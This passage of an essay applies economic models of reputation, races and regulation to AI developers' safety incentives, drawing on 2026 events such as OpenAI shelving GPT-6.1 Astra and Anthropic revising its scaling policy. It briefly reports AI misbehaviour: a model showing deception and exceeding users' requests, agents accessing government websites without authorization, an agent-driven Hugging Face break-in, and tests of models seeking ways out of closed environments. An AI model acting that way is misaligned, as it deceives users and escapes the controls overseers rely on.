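- Unsafe products are widely used.
- Safe products are widely used.

The third outcome occurs when the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety and users still find it worthwhile to check at least occasionally. A penalty alone may not be enough because a developer without users gains nothing by paying for safety, and users who can't check won't know when a product has become safe.

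A further problem is that checking lowers a user's payoff, so users have less reason to check developers as developers become safer. To illustrate this with made-up payoffs, suppose a safe product adds 10 to a user's payoff in each of ten rounds, and an unsafe one subtracts 10. If one developer in five is unsafe, checking every round is better than trusting blindly as long as each check lowers the payoff by less than 1.8. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, that limit falls to 0.09.

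But developers may be safe only because users check. Suppose there is no penalty for being unsafe, and safety uses up 30 per cent of what a developer earns from its users. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer keeps the users who never check and loses the others after the first round. Being safe is then more profitable only if more than a third of users check. Each user would rather leave the checking to someone else, and if too many do, being unsafe becomes more profitable again.

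Users can reduce the burden of checking by doing it only occasionally. A user who checks the first 5 of 100 rounds and then one in ten of the rest makes about 15 checks instead of 100. Bashir and colleagues conclude that policymakers should keep the burden of checking low, and that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough.

The model simplifies the real problem by assuming that a check reveals for certain whether the product is safe. It also counts only harm to the user. If an unsafe product serves its user well but harms other people, the user gains nothing by checking, even if checking is almost free.

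Public reports by evaluators could solve part of this problem, because one investigation can inform many people. METR estimates that its August investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. No ordinary customer would pay that much to investigate one incident, but it amounts to less than a twentieth of a cent for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

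## What does a developer gain by shirking, and how long does it expect to be judged?

Even if outsiders could see everything a developer did, the threat of losing customers would keep an opportunist careful only if effort were a small enough burden (a low κ) and the opportunist were patient enough (a high δ).

The more effort costs, the more patient an opportunist must be to work. In the rare-accident example, raising the cost of effort, κ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the highest yearly interest rate at which an opportunist works from 13 to 5.5 per cent. At κ = 0.5 the limit is 1 per cent.

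### What safety effort uses up

Safety effort takes staff, computing power and time, but recent figures for the share of staff or computing power that developers spend on it are hard to find. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, a phrase that could mean 10 per cent or 40 per cent.

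Computing power is expensive partly because customers want it too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026 because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model had strained its capacity. When capacity is short, chips running safety tests can't serve paying customers. The tests can be large. For example, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to search for ways out of the closed environments where it trains and tests new ones.

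Delay is probably the largest cost, and a safety budget would not include it. If a model would sell for ten months before a newer one replaced it, one extra month of testing would lose the developer a tenth of its sales, so κ would be 0.1 even before counting testers' pay. If the model would sell for ten years, the same month would lose less than 1 per cent.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". If he is right, careful developers get better staff, which offsets some of what they give up for safety and so lowers κ. But Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, so he doesn't think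 safety effort is always commercially worthwhile.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

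This safety effort visibly slowed OpenAI down, though perhaps by only weeks, since the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss to protect third parties. A model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions is a bad product, so even an opportunist might have held it back. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. It confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. The confirmation came two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

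In addition to the shelving, OpenAI's stricter requirements are slowing its releases, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause in training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a lab that holds back on its own can fall behind.

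### When care hands the lead to a rival

A developer that spends two months on extra tests gives its rivals two months to overtake it, so it may lose customers by being careful. In Kartik and colleagues' model, a politician who works gives up κ, but the effort doesn't make any challenger more attractive.

The rare-accident formula can include a case in which effort uses up a tenth of the benefit of the position and also raises the yearly chance that a rival takes the developer's customers with a better model.

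| Extra yearly chance of losing the position because of effort | Highest yearly interest rate at which an opportunist works |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 8% |
| 1 percentage point | 3% |
| 1.3 percentage points or more | none |

These numbers are made up, but they show how sensitive discipline is to competition when accidents are rare. Effort lowers the yearly risk of an accident by only 1.5 percentage points, so an increase of slightly less than that in the risk of being overtaken is enough to remove the developer's reason to make the effort.

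### A race for one large prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied an early model of such a race. Two developers compete over an average of W rounds for a prize B, which goes to the first to build a dominant AI system. In each round they also share a smaller benefit b from selling products. Taking precautions costs c per round. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

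The table gives the developer's average payoff per round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Developer is unsafe** | (1 − r)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − r)[sB/(2W) + b/2] |

To see what this implies, take B/W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and r = 0.6. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
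|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends up with 31, although each would get 51 if both were safe.

When the prize is large, Han and colleagues find that this conflict arises if the risk of disaster is between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, that range is 33 to 78 per cent. Above it, developers who copy whatever works best end up acting safely. Below it, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, so in the model racing is also the preferred outcome for society.

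That last conclusion depends on counting only the two developers' payoffs, which makes a 30 per cent chance of disaster acceptable if the prize makes up for it. If the disaster also harmed third parties, society would want precautions at much lower risks, and private and public interests would conflict over a wider range of risks.

Han and colleagues find that a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does nothing to make the race safer, even though responding to what the other did last time often helps people cooperate in repeated dealings. One likely reason is that an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time the other developer responds, and a slight lead is enough to win the prize.

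Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down unsafe ones, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Strong enough punishment makes safe behavior prevail throughout the range of conflict, even though punishing also slows the punisher. But punishment can hold back useful innovation when risks are low. Rewards that help safe developers move faster avoid this drawback.

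### Paying the regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race. The government licenses them, and every AI company must use one. A regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. Each company sees which its regulator chose before deciding whether to be safe, and must slow down if caught being unsafe.

Governments might want to pay regulators for each unsafe company they catch. Bova and colleagues call these payments bounty incentives and find that they undermine themselves. Suppose good detection costs a regulator 1 per company and the bounty is 5. If detection deters every company, the regulator catches nobody, so it earns no bounties and loses 1 per company. It does better to stop investing in detection, and the companies then become unsafe again.

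One recommendation is to pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behavior they should have caught. With a payment of 2 per company, a good regulator keeps 1 after its costs, while a bad one gets nothing if the government discovers what it missed. The government must therefore still be able to check the regulators' work, which is hard when the technology is new.

Neither this model nor the newer one by Bashir and colleagues follows individual developers' reputations over many years, whereas the replacement model does this for politicians.

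### Developers in their final term

A developer that expects to fail, to be bought, or to get so far ahead that customers have no alternative may resemble a politician who cannot run again.

Suppose a developer is very patient, with δ = 0.98, but there is a 10 per cent chance each year that outside judgement stops mattering to it. If it gets nothing after that, its effective discount factor, δρ in Kartik and colleagues' model, is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. The rare-accident example requires at least 0.885, so the developer shirks.

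Selection may not make up for this. Customers have to start searching again if the end comes through failure or a takeover, and they are stuck with the leading developer if it comes through a decisive lead. In this example, a shirking developer has about an 85 per cent chance of reaching the end before its first accident, so customers would have learned very little about it by then.

Even so, a developer's last years are less dangerous than a politician's known final term, which would remove the incentive to make an effort in that term and every earlier one. A developer doesn't know when it will stop being judged, so its incentive to protect its position weakens but never disappears.

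Unlike a developer that expects to fail, one that expects a decisive lead also has a large future profit to protect. The table extends the same made-up example. A developer with a decisive lead keeps the full benefit of its position forever without any effort, which is worth 50 at δ = 0.98.

| What follows when judgement stops | What a year of effort earns | What a year of shirking gains | What an opportunist does |
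|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.097 | 0.10 | Shirks |
| A decisive lead half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.36 | 0.10 | Works |
| The same, but shirking raises the yearly chance of the lead from 5% to 6% | 0.36 | 0.59 | Shirks |

In the middle row, the prospect of the lead raises the value of the developer's position from 7.4 to 27.4. The developer could lose all of that in an accident, so the prospect gives it a reason to take care. In the last row, shirking also raises the developer's chance of gaining the lead. An increase of one percentage point is enough to change the decision, because it is worth 0.98 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, nearly five times the direct saving.

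People who disagree about whether a race makes developers careless may therefore be disagreeing about whether an accident or a delay is more likely to make a developer lose. The Hugging Face break-in might be a reason to worry more about accidents. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out only weeks after OpenAI had meant to launch the model it shelved, and at that pace even a short delay can matter.

### Accidents too large to learn from

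Customers can replace a developer after an accident only if both still exist. They can leave after a chatbot gives bad legal advice. If a catastrophe destroys the developer, customers learn about a company that no longer exists, and if it destroys much of society, there may be no customers left to learn from it. Customers searching for a good type therefore have to rely on smaller accidents. A developer that prevented those but neglected rare disasters would have an excellent record until the first disaster.

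A catastrophe would still hurt the developer responsible, but a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would lower the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would prevent an average of $5 billion of harm a year, five times what it costs. But even if courts made the company pay everything it owned, the precaution would save the company an average of only $0.5 billion a year, so an opportunist would skip it.

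Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout lists this as one reason firms take too little care, along with the hope of a government bailout, which limits their losses further. Insurance could make firms even less careful by covering part of the remaining loss. It could also help if the insurer inspects the developer and charges more when it finds shirking. The developer then pays for carelessness every year instead of only after a disaster.

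Nuclear power has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiation damage at the most insurance it can get. Victims would be paid quickly, but the damage could be far greater than the cap. The paper nonetheless suggests that a cap could serve as a reward for AI developers that adopt strict safety standards. But it would also leave those developers with even less to lose in a catastrophe.

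### Small failures as warnings

Small failures may give enough warning to prevent large ones. Amodei writes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. He wants every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

OpenAI did react to it, pausing its most advanced training in August 2026 and moving resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two concerns, the break-in and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. That evidence came from a test, before any harm had occurred.

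Neither warning required customers to leave, which is encouraging because a developer alarmed by its own failures can become careful faster than its customers can punish it. But the same company paused training again in September, after its agents had entered government websites, so the first round of changes had not been enough. Warnings also help only with failures that start small, and an AI system that helps someone design a biological weapon might not cause any minor outbreaks first.

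### A law to slow everyone down

If taking care puts a developer at a disadvantage mainly because rivals don't wait, developers might accept a delay that applied to all of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with staff in September, but Siddiqui notes that getting rivals to agree might be difficult. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for developers to act jointly and for government measures that change their incentives.

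In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law covering the most advanced AI:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human control.
- Government can slow development further, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

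The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The gap fits the race model, in which a developer that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. In the earlier made-up table, the highest interest rate at which an opportunist works is 3 per cent. A law that removed the extra risk of being overtaken would raise it to 13 per cent.

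Anthropic accepted one longer delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it on 30 November, and according to Parekh the company will wait at least six weeks before it starts training its next model. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or hoped that a law would slow Anthropic's competitors. We can't tell which from one morning's trading, but the rise is no sign that investors punish every delay.

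David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Two months earlier, Karpf had agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front gains if everyone has to slow down. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for regulation that developers don't write.

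On the other hand, a wait before using much stronger models would most restrict the leading developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic's support for the law doesn't reveal its motives, because a good type would want the law to make rivals careful, and an opportunist might want it because taking care is less of a competitive disadvantage when everyone has to do it.

The effect on new companies matters more for replacement. Risk assessments and audits take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If the law kept newcomers out, customers would have fewer places to go after an accident, and their threat to leave would be weaker. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks works roughly this way. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level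 of ability, but the proposal doesn't yet specify where the levels should be.

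## Are there good types among AI developers, and do they stay good?

Even if customers noticed shirking and left because of it, selection could work only if some of the developers they tried were good types, new developers kept arriving, and the good ones stayed good. Kartik and colleagues build all of this into their model.

### What makes a developer a good type

A developer is a good type if it would make the effort even if nobody could ever find out. Suppose its staff discover a fault in a model just before release, and fixing it would take a month. Customers, regulators and journalists will never learn about the fault, and nobody will be able to trace the harm it causes. A good type would still delay the release to fix the fault, while an opportunist would not.

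Good types in the model work whatever anyone else does, so a developer can have good intentions without being a good type. A developer that cares about everyone's safety might still skip the month's work because it expects a more careless rival to take the lead. It wouldn't be an opportunist either, since it isn't trying to protect its own position.

Customers learn even less from a public mission. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three companies that have different legal forms but all say they want to benefit humanity.

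| Company | Legal form |
|---|---|
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation |
| OpenAI | First a nonprofit, then a "capped-profit" hybrid, now a public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | A public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust |

A public benefit corporation's charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit, but an opportunist can adopt such a charter too. If good types and opportunists are equally likely to have one, a developer with a reputation of 20 per cent still has that reputation after customers read its charter.

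Lévesque concludes that all three companies put their financial interests first when these conflict with the mission. If so, none of them is a good type, though some of Anthropic's decisions are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

### Do only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier?

Some critics think that no leading developer can remain a good type for long. Their argument goes as follows:

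1. Building the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power.
2. Only investors and technology companies that want a profit will pay for it.
3. They can withdraw their money or their computers from a developer that gives up profit for safety.
4. Any developer that stays at the frontier must therefore act like a profit-maximizer, whatever its founders wanted.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing that Lévesque cites. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

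The second premise is mostly right. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is very rich. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. But that wealth consists of OpenAI shares, so the foundation can't spend it on computing power without selling them.

For the third premise, critics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman returned within days, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, so Microsoft's leverage was only part of the reason. A supplier has less leverage over a developer that can go elsewhere, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights but gave Microsoft a 27 per cent stake in the company.

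The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Investors see little more of a developer's safety effort than customers do, and they can't punish effort they don't notice. They will notice a delayed product or a fall in profits, but a developer with a comfortable lead can afford some unprofitable safety effort, and some safety effort pays for itself. Financial pressure therefore mainly threatens effort that is both expensive and visible.

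Even moderate pressure could make good types scarcer over time. In a made-up example, one developer in five starts as a good type. Each year, good types have a 20 per cent chance of falling behind the frontier, and opportunists have a 10 per cent chance. Good types would make up 12 per cent of the developers still at the frontier after five years and 7 per cent after ten. Voters in the replacement model make good types more common in office, but investors could make them less common at the frontier before customers had learned which developers to keep.

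### Anthropic drops a guarantee

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. The company dropped that guarantee in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

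What Anthropic still promises unconditionally depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it promises specific projects, such as logging all critical development work and checking the logs for threats, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such models will be. It also promises to do more if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

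The new policy added obligations to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

On a favourable reading, Anthropic responded reasonably to changed conditions. Suppose that releasing a model would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while holding it back would add 0.5 because careless rivals would gain customers and influence. Releasing it is then safer, and a promise to hold it back would do harm. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it announced the change instead of quietly breaking its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about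 constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

On a less favourable reading, Anthropic's commitment to safety effort always depended on how much it would have to give up. It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the guarantee before keeping it required any sacrifice. An opportunist would have made the same argument. Outsiders can't check whether holding a model back would add 0.5 percentage points or 0.1, and at 0.1 the argument supports holding it back.

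Dropping a promise doesn't prove that effort fell. But if Anthropic's effort depends on its rivals, it isn't a good type in the model's sense on either reading. If rivals became more careful, the first reading predicts that Anthropic would do more, as it has promised, while the second predicts that it would find another reason not to. A law that made every developer slow down could therefore reveal something about Anthropic's motives, if outsiders looked at what it did beyond the legal minimum.

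### OpenAI changes its form

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, and in June 2026 OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

In the favourable account, OpenAI kept its purpose and changed only how it raised money. Before the latest restructuring, OpenAI said the change would let it raise the capital its mission needed, and that its charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions. The foundation still controls the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special class of shares would let the foundation keep control of the board even if it sold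 its 26 per cent stake.

On a less favourable account, OpenAI loosened its limits on profit whenever they got in the way of raising money. If so, it may loosen the remaining ones too. Control by a nonprofit matters only if its directors sometimes insist on something investors would reject. The directors tried to replace the chief executive in 2023 and failed. A special class of shares protects the foundation's votes, but it couldn't have stopped the staff from leaving.

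Both companies may have needed the money to stay at the frontier. Such a need explains why a developer gave up a constraint, but it doesn't show that the developer would have kept it if nobody had been watching.

### How a company's motives can change

A politician in the replacement model is one person whose type never changes. A company's decisions depend on its leaders, owners and staff, and all of them can change while its name and record stay the same.

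Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees since seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and that most early staff came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision.

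Growth can dilute a culture even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 of a company's first 100 employees joined mainly out of concern for safety, but only 30 per cent of the next 4,900 did. Then 31 per cent of all 5,000 would have joined for that reason.

Some safety researchers have turned against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted to ban the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. Their complaint was more about what Anthropic is building than about shirking on tests. It could still be right, since a developer can test each model thoroughly and still move too fast.

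Public ownership adds pressure, though not mainly through votes. Ann Lipton, a law professor cited in Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, says that Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust together hold governance power. New shareholders may still influence the company through its share price, which affects how easily it can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth. The trust can delay or stop a release on safety grounds, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points out that it has no authority over day-to-day decisions. Shirking usually happens in those decisions, for example when a manager shortens a test.

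When motives can change, a long good record is weaker evidence of a developer's current motives. Suppose customers know that a developer starts as a good type, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that it permanently becomes an opportunist. After ten years, the chance that it is still a good type is 60 per cent. If the accident rate is 0.5 per cent a year with effort and 2 per cent without, ten years without an accident raise that chance only to 62 per cent. Customers would learn more from asking who runs the company now, who left and why.

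### Where new developers come from

In the replacement model, voters can always try another newcomer, but a customer who gives up on every leading AI developer has few alternatives, because a newcomer needs billions of dollars to compete at the frontier.

The nearest equivalent to a fresh candidate is a company founded by experienced staff who left another developer. Anthropic is the clearest example. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also includes Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and Mistral in its account of how people moved through the industry.

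Companies founded by people who resigned because their employer was careless may be more likely than average to be careful. In the earlier worked example with p = 0.8, customers had to try an average of 6.7 developers to find a permanent good type when one newcomer in five was good. If two in five were good, they would have to try only 3.3. If a new developer arrived every three years, the wait for that many would fall from about 17 years to 7.

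But the departures may leave the original developer less careful, and the new one needs money from the same kinds of investors. The new developer also adds to the race, which can make every delay riskier for its rivals. Amodei accepts this tension, arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. A careful newcomer could therefore be a good choice for its own customers and still make the industry less safe.

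### What would count as evidence

A developer's commercial sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its mission statement. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months.

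If Amodei is right, Anthropic accepted a substantial loss. But it also had reasons to fear the consequences of a cyberattack that used its model, and he chose the examples himself in reply to a critic.

The latest delay is weaker evidence. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic postponed training its next model in November, it was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety work. That slows its model development. But Anthropic publicly announced the move less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and the share price rose, so an opportunist might have done the same. Anthropic gave up more when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but that refusal was just as public.

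A developer's choices are most informative when it didn't expect anyone to notice them. Suppose 80 per cent of good types would take a certain costly precaution, whether or not anyone was watching. If half of opportunists would take it in public, seeing a developer do so raises its reputation from 20 to 29 per cent. If only 5 per cent would take it in private, discovering that a developer did so raises its reputation from 20 to 80 per cent.

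Outsiders might find such evidence in documents a court makes a company disclose, or in former employees' accounts of a fault that the company fixed at great expense and never mentioned. Evaluators inside a company are less useful for this if its managers know they are there, because being watched gives an opportunist a reason to work on safety. That makes the company safer but also makes it look like a good type. Evaluators could learn more about motives from records of decisions made before they arrived, at least until developers start to expect those records to be checked.
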